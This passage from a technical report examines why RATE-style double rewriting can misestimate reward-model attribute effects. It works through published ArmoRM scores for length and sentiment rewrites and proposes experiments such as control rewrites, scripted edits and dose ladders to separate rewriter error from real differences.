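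Suppose that every rewrite that adds the attribute has an average error of $e_{\text{add}}$, and every rewrite that removes it has an average error of $e_{\text{remove}}$, whichever group the response came from and whichever rewrite came first. For responses that lack the attribute, the first rewrite adds and the second removes, so $b_{\text{add}} = e_{\text{add}}$ and $\rho_0 = e_{\text{remove}}$. For responses that have it, $b_{\text{remove}} = e_{\text{remove}}$ and $\rho_1 = e_{\text{add}}$. Then

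$$\text{ATU}_2 - \text{ATU} = e_{\text{add}} - e_{\text{remove}} = \text{ATT}_2 - \text{ATT}.$$

Both estimates are wrong by the same amount, and the difference between them is right.

In the invented hedging example from the start, adding hedges shifts the score by −1.5 and removing them shifts it by +0.9. A second rewrite lets us tell whether the gap of −0.6 comes from leftover hedges or from a larger penalty in responses that do not normally hedge, which we cannot tell from a single rewrite.

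| Cause of the gap | $\text{ATU}_2$ | $\text{ATT}_2$ | $\rho_0$ | $\rho_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal leaves 40% of a uniform penalty of 1.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| The penalty is 1.5 in unhedged responses and 0.9 in hedged ones | −1.5 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the rewriter does not remove every hedge, both estimates understate the true effect of −1.5 but agree with each other, and the gap appears in the residual for responses that originally had no hedges. If instead the penalty differs between the groups, the estimates differ and the residuals are zero.

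The shared bias can still mislead an auditor about the size of an effect. The earlier rewriter adds or deletes a useful sentence, worth 0.5 points, along with the flattery. The double rewrite still gives an effect of 0.5 in both groups, although flattery itself has none. The residuals are also zero, because rewriting twice restores the original useful content. RATE cancels an off-target change only if both rewritten texts contain it, and here only the flattering version has the extra sentence.

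*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate language model judges, checks the rewrites for this kind of error. It breaks the difference between a pair of scores into parts due to the intended change, accidental changes to whatever the judge is supposed to evaluate, other unintended changes, and noise. The checks should keep the unintended changes small compared with the intended one, but they don't have to remove every error. An auditor using RATE would need a similar check for changes that appear when the attribute is added and disappear when it is removed, since neither the estimates nor the residuals reveal them.

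### When the second rewrite drifts further

RATE is more vulnerable to a difference between the first rewrite and the second. Suppose the second rewrite moves the text further in the rewriter's preferred direction, so that its error exceeds that of the first by $d$ points in both groups. Then $\rho_0 = b_{\text{add}} + d$ and $\rho_1 = b_{\text{remove}} + d$, and the bias formulas give

$$\text{ATU}_2 = \text{ATU} - d, \qquad \text{ATT}_2 = \text{ATT} + d.$$

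The biases have opposite signs because the second rewrite is the version without the attribute in one group and the version with it in the other. The estimated difference is therefore off by twice the drift:

$$\text{ATT}_2 - \text{ATU}_2 = (\text{ATT} - \text{ATU}) + 2d.$$

If the second rewrite in the first table added another 0.2 points, the estimated effect would be 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 for responses that lack the attribute and 3.7 − 2.5 = 1.2 for those that have it. The true effect is 1.0 in both groups. The method would have replaced the original artificial gap of 1.0 with one of 0.4, which is easier to mistake for a real difference between the groups.

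The drift partly cancels in the ATE. If a share $p$ of responses has the attribute, the bias is $pd - (1-p)d = (2p-1)d$. The bias is zero when half the responses have the attribute and close to $-d$ when very few do.

#### How much texts change after the first rewrite

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on whether drift is likely. They had language models paraphrase human-written sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The texts settled into a cycle in which each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds before, rather than moving steadily further from the originals. On a scale where 1 means every paraphrase is identical to the one two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and other models scored between 0.60 and 0.86 in English.

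They also measured how hard it was for a model to reconstruct a text from its paraphrase. This was hardest for the original text and quickly became easier in later rounds, which suggests that the largest one-way change happens when a human text first passes through the rewriter. That supports RATE's central idea of comparing two rewritten texts, since the comparison leaves that change out.

Even so, $d$ may not be zero. Reconstruction kept getting easier after the first paraphrase, so the second rewrite may still move a text closer to the model's typical output. Because odd and even rounds formed separate clusters, a first and a second rewrite could also differ systematically even after the process stabilizes. If the reward model scored one cluster higher than the other, the difference would enter the RATE estimate as drift.

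It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to attribute rewrites. Paraphrasing is meant to change the wording, which an attribute rewrite is supposed to leave alone. On longer passages, the cycle was weaker for informal-to-formal style transfer (0.65), the task closest to changing an attribute, than for paraphrasing (0.80). The experiment also compared texts by the number of edits separating them rather than by reward model scores, and many edits may make no difference to a score.

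One way to avoid drift is to compare texts that have each gone through the rewriter once. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues for a baseline of this kind in tests of language models. Any edit that changes the factor of interest also changes the wording in incidental ways, so the paper compares the edit's effect with that of edits that preserve the meaning. Against this baseline, a model's response to a change in a patient's gender was not enough to conclude that the model was especially sensitive to gender, but a clear gender bias remained when the task was to infer people's occupations from their biographies.

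An auditor of a reward model could likewise have a rewriter add hedges to an unhedged response, have the same rewriter paraphrase the original without adding any, and compare the two scores. Each text would be rewritten only once, so drift from a second rewrite could not affect the result. But a paraphrase probably changes more of the wording than adding only hedges does, so the two texts may not get the same score bonus from being rewritten.

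#### Content that the rewriter cannot put back

A second rewrite can also fall short because the first has destroyed information. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, a user asks for hit songs from the early 2000s and receives a numbered list of five. GPT-4o was told to make the response less helpful and reduced it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When told to make that more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction to a list but supplied no songs. The first rewrite lowered the score by 0.043, while the second raised it by only 0.009, and RATE uses the smaller figure as the effect of helpfulness on this response. In another sample, the first rewrite reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking." GPT-4o asked for more details when told to make this more helpful.

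This failure mainly affects responses that started out helpful, because a rewriter that starts from an unhelpful response can add information and then delete it again. Lost content should therefore make the estimated ATT too small without doing the same to the ATU. Some of the difference that Reber and colleagues found between the ATT and ATU of helpfulness in HelpSteer could come from GPT-4o failing to restore lost content.

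If the rewriter saw the original response before the second rewrite, it could restore the songs. But it might also restore the typos and awkward phrasing, and RATE works only if those stay out. Hedging, flattery and list formatting should be easier to handle than helpfulness, because a rewriter can restore them without knowing what the first rewrite deleted.

### Tests of the method

The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, as expected, in two experiments. One used typos and initial vowels. The other measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, using samples of 9,374 film reviews each. As length and sentiment became more correlated in these samples, the naive estimate closely followed the correlation, while the single-rewrite estimate fell only slightly below zero.

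In the HelpSteer experiment on helpfulness and complexity, which used 5,148 responses and a general reward model, the double-rewrite estimate stayed steady as the share of complex responses that were also helpful rose from 50% to 100%. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on that model's scores, so this result shows only that the correlation does not distort the estimate. The experiment also gives little support for adding the second rewrite, because the estimate from one rewrite was nearly constant too.

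The ATE estimates in the classifier and HelpSteer experiments cannot reveal drift from the second rewrite. Reber and colleagues kept every sample balanced, so half the responses had the attribute whatever the correlation. With $p = \tfrac12$, the drift term $(2p-1)d$ is zero. If the second rewrite had raised every score by a further 0.2 points, the ATT would have been 0.2 too high and the ATU 0.2 too low, and these errors would have cancelled in the ATE.

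A balanced sample also makes the single-rewrite method look more accurate than it is. Its estimate of the ATE is off by $(1-p)\,b_{\text{add}} - p\,b_{\text{remove}}$. When $p = \tfrac12$, this is half the difference between the two bonuses, so equal bonuses cancel, however large they are. This may be why one rewrite did so well on the sentiment classifier when length and sentiment were uncorrelated. Checking whether rewriting twice gets the ATT and the ATU right would require testing each separately against a known answer, or using samples in which the attribute is rare.

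#### Results for working reward models

Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several of the highest-ranking reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses. They divided each effect by the spread of the scores to make models with different scales comparable. The company NCSOFT had trained a reward model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for long responses. The improvement on length looked large by the naive method but smaller by RATE, which also suggested that the new model might have started to penalise complexity by accident.

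These results can't be checked against a known answer, and they compare RATE with the naive method, which has problems that even a single rewrite would fix. The more relevant comparison for the add-remove gap is in an appendix, where Reber and colleagues chart the ATT, ATU and ATE under single and double rewriting. By the identity above, on the scale of the raw scores, the double-rewrite ATT minus the single-rewrite ATT is $\rho_1$, and the single-rewrite ATU minus the double-rewrite ATU is $\rho_0$.

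An earlier version of the paper concludes that rewriting twice gives substantially different estimates from rewriting once. The residuals must therefore be substantial in at least some datasets, which fits the finding that ArmoRM scored twice-rewritten texts differently from the originals. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are both positive, a single rewrite overstates the ATU and understates the ATT relative to RATE, and the second rewrite removes $\rho_0 + \rho_1$ from the gap between them.

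## The gap split into its parts on published reward scores

Individual rewrites show what the rewriter did to the text, which an average residual cannot. In an appendix, Reber and colleagues print random samples of responses with ArmoRM scores for the original, the first rewrite and the second rewrite. These scores are all that is needed to calculate the residual identity, $G = (\text{ATU}_2 - \text{ATT}_2) + \rho_0 + \rho_1$. Reber and colleagues do not calculate the gap for these samples, so the averages and splits that follow were calculated for this report from their scores.

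A gap of 0.02 is not negligible for ArmoRM, whose scores look tiny because of how it works. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and trained a second network to weight the ratings according to the prompt. To fit the weights, they multiplied score differences by a factor before converting them into probabilities. The factor started at 100, at which a difference of 0.02 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance of being preferred. This is only a rough guide, because training then adjusted the factor. Nadaf found that ArmoRM's scores for the better and worse responses in RewardBench typically differed by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the category, though that calculation weighted the 19 ratings equally.

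### Length in ELI5 answers

The first sample contains eight ELI5 answers, four labelled short and four labelled long. In the table, the shift compares the first rewrite with the original, the effect compares the two rewrites (longer minus shorter), and the residual compares the second rewrite with the original. The last three columns are rounded.

| Answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Shift | Effect from two rewrites | Residual |
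|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Short, then lengthened* | | | | | | |
| Shooter game controls | 0.11672 | 0.15462 | 0.14736 | +0.0379 | +0.0073 | +0.0306 |
| Solid-state drives | 0.13385 | 0.17354 | 0.16327 | +0.0397 | +0.0103 | +0.0294 |
| Aluminium foil | 0.07861 | 0.09543 | 0.10411 | +0.0168 | −0.0087 | +0.0255 |
| Industrialisation | 0.10642 | 0.12827 | 0.12078 | +0.0219 | +0.0075 | +0.0144 |
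| **Mean** | | | | **+0.0291** | **+0.0041** | **+0.0250** |
| *Long, then shortened* | | | | | | |
| Cricket and baseball | 0.14019 | 0.13259 | 0.12511 | −0.0076 | −0.0075 | −0.0151 |
| Gravity | 0.07939 | 0.07770 | 0.08309 | −0.0017 | +0.0054 | +0.0037 |
| Digg | 0.13708 | 0.11329 | 0.10987 | −0.0238 | −0.0034 | −0.0272 |
| Bombing a hurricane | 0.13520 | 0.13426 | 0.13970 | −0.0009 | +0.0054 | +0.0045 |
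| **Mean** | | | | **−0.0085** | **0.0000** | **−0.0085** |

The gap is 0.0291 − 0.0085 = +0.0206. An auditor who rewrote each answer once would conclude that adding length changes the score more than three times as much as removing it. After two rewrites, length has almost no effect in either group, and the gap splits into

$$+0.0206 = (0.0041 - 0.0000) + 0.0250 - 0.0085.$$

The residuals account for 80% of the gap. Wang, Xiong and colleagues had tried to stop ArmoRM from rewarding length. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, choosing the multiple so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity in a reference dataset. Removing a correlation across different responses doesn't guarantee that lengthening a given response won't change its score, but the double-rewrite estimates are small, which is consistent with their aim.

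All four short answers gained, but the long answers lost on average because of the Digg and cricket answers. The other two long answers gained slightly. A rewriter that polished every answer equally would instead produce two positive residuals.

The short originals have obvious flaws. The answer about shooter games has no capital letters and begins with "it" without saying what "it" is. Both rewrites open by naming the control scheme of first-person shooters. The answer about foil misspells "from" as "form", and GPT-4o corrected the error in the first rewrite. In the second, it also changed the claim that foil "will definitely" keep things from heating to say that it "can", which altered the answer's confidence as well as its length.

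A ninth answer, which Reber and colleagues print in full, suggests that the residuals of the short answers do not come from extra words that GPT-4o failed to remove. The answer explains why shaking a limb after a stretch feels good. The original has 71 words and scores 0.11335. The longer version scores 0.12670, and GPT-4o then shortened it to 56 words, which raised the score to 0.13770. GPT-4o had removed a placeholder for a missing link and repaired a garbled clause about nerves that resist the stretch "by opposing muscles to contract". Including this answer would reduce the double-rewrite ATU from 0.0041 to 0.0011 and leave the average residual of the short answers at about 0.025.

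The long answers seem to have lost content instead. Padding a shortened answer restores its word count but not necessarily its detail. The original Digg answer moves straight on to the site's superior look, but after GPT-4o shortened and then lengthened it, the opening was about "quite a journey" from one platform to another.

Whether that loss is rewriter error depends on what the auditor means by length. If a longer answer is supposed to contain more information, the first rewrite correctly removed details and the second failed to restore them. If a longer answer is supposed to give the same information in more words, the first rewrite should have kept the details.

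For the full ELI5 data, too, Reber and colleagues describe the single-rewrite estimates as drastically different from the double-rewrite ones.

### Sentiment in HH-RLHF responses

The second sample contains ten assistant responses. The effect from two rewrites is now the score of the positive rewrite minus the score of the negative rewrite.

| Response | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Shift | Effect from two rewrites | Residual |
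|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Labelled negative, then made positive* | | | | | | |
| Open burning | 0.09514 | 0.09364 | 0.08196 | −0.0015 | +0.0117 | −0.0132 |
| Feeling sick | 0.09101 | 0.09153 | 0.09153 | +0.0005 | 0.0000 | +0.0005 |
| "Task rabbit" | 0.07668 | 0.10774 | 0.09397 | +0.0311 | +0.0138 | +0.0173 |
| Relaxation | 0.10144 | 0.10041 | 0.09213 | −0.0010 | +0.0083 | −0.0093 |
| Bouillabaisse | 0.10048 | 0.10231 | 0.05058 | +0.0018 | +0.0517 | −0.0499 |
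| Cigarettes | 0.04772 | 0.04935 | 0.05235 | +0.0016 | −0.0030 | +0.0046 |
| **Mean** | | | | **+0.0054** | **+0.0137** | **−0.0083** |
| *Labelled positive, then made negative* | | | | | | |
| Musicians | 0.07917 | 0.06890 | 0.07473 | −0.0103 | +0.0058 | −0.0044 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.10677 | 0.03869 | 0.10896 | −0.0681 | +0.0703 | +0.0022 |
| Books | 0.10364 | 0.07585 | 0.10008 | −0.0278 | +0.0242 | −0.0036 |
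| Vegetables | 0.10898 | 0.08953 | 0.10735 | −0.0195 | +0.0178 | −0.0016 |
| **Mean** | | | | **−0.0314** | **+0.0295** | **−0.0019** |

The gap is now negative:

$$-0.0260 = (0.0137 - 0.0295) - 0.0083 - 0.0019.$$

About 61% of the gap, or −0.0158, remains after the second rewrite. Sentiment appears to affect scores twice as much in responses that were positive to begin with, but the texts suggest other reasons for the difference.

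Neutral responses labelled negative, such as the one about bouillabaisse, had a negative tone after two rewrites, so their residuals reflect sentiment rather than polish. The bouillabaisse residual of −0.0499 accounts for its group's average, because the other five residuals sum to almost exactly zero. The advice to try some relaxation techniques became "It's frustrating to try some basic relaxation techniques", which discourages the user from following it.

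The "task rabbit" response supplies 96% of the summed add shift. The original response asks the user what "task rabbit" means. When told to make it positive, GPT-4o explained the service instead. Reber and colleagues report that GPT-4o often answered responses phrased as questions, and that they told it not to do so for this dataset. The rise of 0.0311 therefore mostly measures the difference between asking for clarification and giving an answer. The second rewrite is still an explanation, so the double-rewrite estimate removes that difference, as intended, by comparing two explanations, and gives a smaller effect of 0.0138.

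The double rewrite cannot do the same for the positive responses, which often became false or useless when made negative. Besides reversing what the degree offers, GPT-4o changed vegetables from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices". It also relabelled a list of recommended musicians as "criticisms", then as "praises", without changing the names shown in the sample. These errors appear only in the negative rewrites, so they remain in the double-rewrite estimate.

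The response about feeling sick shows a simpler failure. Its two rewrites begin with the same words and have the same score to five decimal places, so GPT-4o probably returned the text unchanged the second time. If so, the row's estimated effect of zero doesn't measure how ArmoRM responds to the attribute.

Reber and colleagues also print eight IMDB film reviews with their sentiment reversed, and reviews usually have a clear sentiment. The same calculation gives a gap of only −0.0029 for these reviews, with a double-rewrite ATU of 0.0069 and ATT of 0.0078. A small gap is what one would expect if neutral responses and false statements caused much of the HH-RLHF gap, but eight reviews are very weak evidence. Reversing the sentiment of reviews can also produce nonsense. After the rewrite, one reviewer gives a film "a 2 instead of a 1" but calls it "without a doubt the best movie".

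### Dropping one response at a time

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) proposes a way to measure how much a study's conclusions depend on a small fraction of its data. Large datasets require an approximation because they have too many subsets to test. With ten responses, one can drop each in turn and recalculate.

| Response dropped | Gap | Part that survives the second rewrite | Share of the gap |
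|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.0260 | −0.0158 | 61% |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.0138 | −0.0022 | 16% |
| "Task rabbit" | −0.0311 | −0.0158 | 51% |
| Bouillabaisse | −0.0253 | −0.0234 | 93% |

An auditor would attribute most of the gap to the rewriter if the degree response were dropped, but almost none of it if the bouillabaisse response were dropped instead. The surviving part stays negative when any one response is dropped, but becomes +0.0019 when both the degree and book responses are. In the full sample, the surviving part has a standard error of about 0.016, as large as the estimate itself. So these ten responses illustrate the arithmetic but cannot establish that ArmoRM treats sentiment differently in the two groups.

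The length result is steadier, since the residuals account for at least 66% of the gap whichever of the eight answers is dropped. But the rest of the gap, +0.0041, has a standard error of 0.0054, so the sample is also not enough to tell whether the effect of length differs between short and long answers.

The degree response still belongs in an audit because it was part of a random sample, and GPT-4o may well make similar errors throughout the dataset. A larger sample would reduce the influence of any one response, but if rewriting made one in ten positive responses false, the average would still include the drop in score caused by those falsehoods.

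Results from large samples can also depend on very few observations. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's choices between their answers. Removing 0.003% of those choices could change which model ranked first. Their method also identifies the influential choices so that researchers can read them. An auditor could likewise find the rewrites that most affect the gap and check whether they changed only the intended attribute.

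## Tests that tell the three explanations apart

Reading individual rewrites can reveal a false statement or a lost detail, but not how large the gap would have been without such errors. To find that out, an auditor has to rerun the audit with one thing changed. The table lists six such changes and the result to expect from each if one explanation alone accounted for the gap. Effects that depend on the rest of the text, such as a hedge lowering the score more in a correct answer, are grouped with differences between source responses, so the last column covers only the amount of the attribute.

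| Test | Rewriter error | Different source responses | Different amounts of the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rewrite that leaves the attribute alone | Scores shift, and the shifts add up to the gap | No shift | No shift |
| Insertion and deletion by script | Gap disappears | Gap stays | Gap disappears if both edits cover the same range |
| Ladder of doses | Gap stays when doses match | Gap stays, and the two groups have different curves | Gap disappears when doses match |
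| Responses with and without the attribute to the same prompts | Gap stays, perhaps at a different size | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| Third rewrite | Scores may drift | No drift | No drift |
| Several rewriters | Gap varies by rewriter | Gap stays | Gap stays if all of them add the same amount |

### Control rewrites

In the first test, the auditor asks the same rewriter to edit each original without changing its hedging. If the rewriter's bonus is the same for this edit as for adding or removing a hedge, the mean score change estimates $b_{\text{add}}$ in unhedged responses and $b_{\text{remove}}$ in hedged ones. Their sum is the part of the gap due to the rewriter.

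The control edit should be about as large as the attribute edit. A full paraphrase will probably overstate the bonus. A rewriter told to change nothing may return the original unchanged, which would understate it. For hedging, a reasonable compromise is to have the rewriter reword one clause about as long as a hedge. Even a well-matched control misses errors that occur only when the rewriter changes the attribute, such as leaving a hedge behind or adding a useful sentence along with the flattery.

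*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows how a control can change a conclusion. Zhang and Yang studied why language model judges score research proposals differently after an upgrade. To test whether the newer judge knew more, they gave both versions the same facts about each proposal, which narrowed the difference between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations. As a control, they supplied irrelevant facts in the same format. These narrowed the difference by 0.11 to 0.17, so they attributed the small effect of the relevant facts to format rather than content.

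In a follow-up, two Gemma judges, one older and one newer, scored three forms of each of the 24 proposals whose version differences were most unusual. The three forms were the original text, a version that a language model had compressed to about 69% of the original length, and a version from which the language model had removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis while keeping the length nearly constant.

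Rescoring the originals closely reproduced the differences between versions found earlier (a correlation of 0.93). This check was useful because the judges' scores vary randomly between runs. A reward model that always gives the same text the same score would show no change, so rescoring an original can't replace a control rewrite.

Compression changed the difference between judge versions by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to +0.21), and removing hedges changed it by 0.04 (−0.06 to +0.15). These results don't show whether hedging affects scores, because the difference would have stayed the same if removing hedges had raised both judges' scores by half a point. Zhang and Yang also did not add hedges to any proposal, so their study cannot show whether adding and removing hedges shift scores by different amounts.

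### Changes shared by both directions

Another approach is to look for what additions and removals have in common inside the reward model. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) does this as part of a method for correcting reward model biases. It trains a small network to represent differences between a reward model's internal activations, with one coordinate for each of seven attributes. An extra "artifact" coordinate captures changes common to the rewrites, to keep them out of the attribute coordinates.

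| Attribute | Rewrites used to train its coordinate |
|---|---|
| Length | Expansion and contraction |
| Verbosity | Attribute rewrite minus a matched control rewrite |
| Formatting | Forward and reverse |
| Emojis and exclamation marks | Attribute rewrite minus a matched control rewrite |
| Confidence | Forward and reverse |
| Hedging | None; only natural differences between responses |
| Sycophancy | Forward and reverse, adjusted for artifacts |

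Without the rewrites of named attributes in training, the share of rewrites that moved their coordinate in the expected direction fell from 99% to 75%. The benefit of the artifact coordinate is less clear. Liu and colleagues tested corrected reward models on three benchmarks in which superficial features can mislead a model. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, with one correction per dataset, for networks trained with and without the artifact term.

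| Reward model | RM-Bench-Hard, with / without | Arena-StyleConflict, with / without | JudgeBiasBench, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.42 / 4.51 | 16.35 / 11.65 | 1.29 / 1.57 |
| GRM-3B | 4.04 / 4.50 | 5.95 / 9.90 | 6.64 / 9.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.83 / 10.02 | 31.35 / 37.65 | 11.83 / 14.02 |
| InternLM2-7B | 4.40 / 2.87 | 16.30 / 7.27 | 5.63 / 1.61 |
| GRM-8B | 9.22 / 5.07 | 8.40 / 7.25 | 4.73 / 0.90 |
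| Mean | 6.18 / 5.39 | 15.67 / 14.74 | 6.02 / 5.52 |

The term raises the average gain by less than one point on each of the three benchmarks. InternLM2-7B and GRM-8B do better with it on every benchmark, while GRM-3B and Mistral-7B do better without it. This is at best weak evidence that the rewrites share an off-target change that matters, and it doesn't measure how much such a change adds to a score.

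Liu and colleagues could have measured the gap directly. In the reward models they study, the score is a weighted sum of the final activations plus a constant. If $w$ holds the weights and $\delta$ is the change in activations from an edit, each score shift is $w^\top\delta$, and therefore

$$G = w^\top\big(\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\text{add}}] + \mathbb{E}[\delta_{\text{remove}}]\big).$$

Summing the mean score changes from adding and removing the attribute cancels any effect that reverses when the edit is reversed. What remains could still come from any of the three explanations, but computing it for length, formatting and confidence would take one line of code.

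They describe one such check, which tests whether lengthening and shortening produce roughly symmetric changes, but they report no result for it. The check also measures the length coordinate rather than the score. The changes in length could be symmetric even if polish raised the score in both directions, especially since the artifact coordinate is meant to absorb changes like polish.

### Edits by script

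A script can insert "I think" at the start of a sentence or delete it without changing anything else. If the gap disappears when a script replaces the rewriter, and both versions of the audit change the same number of hedges, the rewriter probably caused the gap.

Inserting a phrase and then deleting it restores the original text, so the two score shifts always cancel. The auditor should therefore use a script to insert hedges into responses originally written without them and to delete hedges from responses originally written with them. The language model rewriter should then add or remove the same number of hedges in the same responses. Subtracting the script's shift from the rewriter's gives an estimate of the rewriter's bonus in each direction.

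Scripts work best for attributes with an exact form. Wang and colleagues used language models to triple the spaces between words, which a script could do and undo perfectly. Hedges are harder to script because, although deleting "it is possible that" usually leaves a grammatical sentence, deleting "might" from "this might help" leaves "this help". An auditor who keeps only responses with deletable hedges learns only about those responses, which may be simpler than the rest. An inserted hedge may also be less natural than one the writer chose, and the reward model could give the response a lower score for that awkwardness.

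### Ladders of doses

To test whether the number of hedges matters, the auditor makes versions of each unhedged response with one, two and three hedges, and removes hedges one at a time from responses that naturally have three. If the gap arose because the edits added and removed different numbers of hedges, it should disappear when the auditor compares adding three hedges with removing three.

A ladder can also expose a rewriter bonus. Let $f(k)$ be the score with $k$ hedges, and suppose every rewrite earns the same bonus $b$. The add shift is then

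$$S_{\text{add}}(k) = f(k) - f(0) + b.$$

As $k$ falls towards zero, the shift approaches the bonus $b$ rather than zero, and a control rewrite measures the shift at $k = 0$. The bonus cancels when the auditor compares two rewrites with different numbers of hedges, since both texts have gone through the rewriter once. But if the rewriter changes more of the text when it adds three hedges than when it adds one, the bonus rises with the number of hedges and looks like part of the curve. Hedges also differ in strength, so the auditor should use the same phrases in every response and vary their order.

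### Responses to the same prompts

One test is to sample several responses to each prompt from one language model and compare the scores of those that happen to hedge with the scores of those that don't. This removes the part of the gap that comes from the mix of prompts, and it requires no rewriting. Wang and colleagues describe this comparison as an alternative definition of bias: for each prompt, the mean score of sampled responses with the attribute minus the mean score of those without it. They don't use it because responses with a rare attribute are hard to sample.

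Where the attribute is common, the natural difference in score between unedited responses with and without it could show which edit gives the wrong estimate. Suppose the attribute's effect is $\tau$ and both edits earn a bonus $b$. Adding the attribute then raises the score by $\tau + b$, removing it lowers the score by $\tau - b$, and the natural difference is $\tau$, halfway between. If the removals are instead incomplete, the natural difference matches the change from additions. This test works only if responses to the same prompt with and without the attribute are otherwise alike. With hedging, for example, they may not be, because a language model may well hedge more when its answer is wrong.

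The paired responses in the audit by He and colleagues also share a prompt. Before any rewriting, a language model marks the phrases in each response that show a behaviour. He and colleagues drop the behaviour if it doesn't clearly distinguish the higher-scoring response from the lower-scoring one. This filter should prevent most of the labelling errors that can create a gap.

After rewriting, He and colleagues check only whether the score rose or fell as expected. Suppose a behaviour has a positive effect $\tau$ in both responses, and both edits earn a bonus $b$, which may be negative. The addition passes when $\tau + b > 0$ and the removal passes when $\tau - b > 0$, so a behaviour passes both checks only if $\tau > |b|$. This helps protect against rewriter error, but the sizes of the two score shifts can still differ by almost $2\tau$.

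Their printed examples show how large the gap can be within one prompt. All three come from a small Skywork reward model.

| Prompt and behaviour | Shift from adding | Shift from removing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM systems: states the source of the information first | +1.199 | −1.403 | −0.204 |
| "Why can cattle fly?": answers directly first | +2.734 | −1.312 | +1.422 |
| "Why are waves always on land?": asks which type of wave | +2.468 | −0.313 | +2.155 |

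The texts suggest different causes. In the waves example, the rewriter replaced an irrelevant question about water on the moon with the new one, so the addition also removed a flaw. In the cattle example, the lower-scoring response had muddled the facts, and the added opening, "No—cattle cannot fly", gave it a clear correct answer. When the rewriter removed the direct opening from the higher-scoring response, the words "so they cannot fly" remained, so the correct answer still appeared, only later.

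He et al. also provide evidence that removals are harder to do well. Two language models graded rewrites of 50 response pairs on a scale of 1 to 10 for making the intended change and no other. When the rewriter received only the instruction, GPT-5-mini gave additions 9.38 and removals 7.97. With the filter and the marked phrases, the scores were 9.60 and 9.32. The gap also narrowed in GPT-4.1-mini's grades, from 9.44 and 8.43 to 9.49 and 9.19. Some of the improvement may come from the filter, since a rewriter can't remove a behaviour that isn't there. The instructions also differ by direction. The removal prompt allows edits beyond the marked phrases if the behaviour would otherwise remain, whereas the addition prompt lets the rewriter give up if no small edit would work. Auditors who want to compare the sizes of the two shifts should keep the instructions as similar as possible.

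### A third rewrite

The double rewrite of Reber and colleagues is vulnerable to drift between the first and second rewrites. The auditor can check for drift by changing the attribute a third time. The first and third rewrites have the same attribute state, so without drift their scores should match on average.

Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the mean errors after the first, second and third rewrites. The drift that distorts the double-rewrite estimates is $d = e_2 - e_1$, but the third rewrite lets us measure $e_3 - e_1$. If the text keeps moving in the same direction by ever smaller steps, $e_3 - e_1$ lies between $d$ and $2d$.

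The test misses drift if rewrites alternate between two clusters, as the repeated paraphrases studied by Wang, Li and colleagues tended to do. In that case $e_3$ equals $e_1$, even if the first and second rewrites differ a great deal. A better use of the extra call is to return the first rewrite to the rewriter with the control instruction. The output has gone through the rewriter twice but has the same amount of hedging as the first rewrite, so the difference between their scores estimates $d$ directly. As with other controls, rewording a clause may not earn the same bonus as changing a hedge.

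### Several rewriters

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters, partly because a bias that appears with several rewriters is more likely to come from the attribute itself. They accepted a bias only if it appeared with at least two of the three. To test this, they doubled the middle of the three p-values and corrected for the number of biases tested. Ten of 17 candidate biases passed both this test for the reward model and a similar test of whether a language model judge disliked the attribute.

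The score changes from each pair of rewriters were positively correlated across individual responses. For the four biases with plotted distributions, the rewriters also mostly produced similar ranges of score changes. This makes it unlikely that the peculiarities of one rewriter caused the results.

Agreement among the three rewriters doesn't rule out habits they all share. Wang and colleagues define bias using two rewrites, one with the attribute and one without, but to save money they used the original as the version without it. Their estimates are therefore add shifts, and each would include any bonus common to all three rewriters. They also checked only whether additions succeeded. Depending on the bias, 77.3% to 99.9% of rewrites had the attribute, but for one bias 33.1% of the originals already had it.

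To test the gap between the two score shifts, an auditor would have each rewriter make both edits on the same set of responses. If the gap varies between rewriters, the auditor should count hedges before attributing the variation to polish, because one rewriter may add a single "perhaps" where another adds three.

### A combined design for hedging

None of these studies measured all the parts of the gap, but one experiment could. The auditor samples 20 answers to each of several hundred prompts from one language model, counts the hedges, and keeps prompts with at least one answer that has no hedges and one that has exactly two. From each such prompt, the auditor takes one answer of each kind and scores ten texts. Let the symbols stand for mean scores:

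- $u$ is the unhedged original, $u_c$ its control rewrite, $u_2$ a rewrite with exactly two hedges, and $u_+$ a rewrite under the ordinary instruction to add hedging.
- $h$ is the hedged original, $h_c$ its control rewrite, $h_0$ a rewrite with both hedges removed, and $h_-$ a rewrite under the ordinary instruction to remove hedging.
- $u_s$ and $h_s$ are versions in which a script inserts two hedges into the unhedged original or deletes both from the hedged one.

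An ordinary audit would report $G = (u_+ - u) + (h_- - h)$. Adding and subtracting the other rewrites splits this exactly:

$$G = \underbrace{(u_2 - u_c) - (h_c - h_0)}_{\text{difference in effects}} + \underbrace{(u_c - u) + (h_c - h)}_{\text{control shifts}} + \underbrace{(u_+ - u_2) + (h_- - h_0)}_{\text{amount of hedging}}.$$

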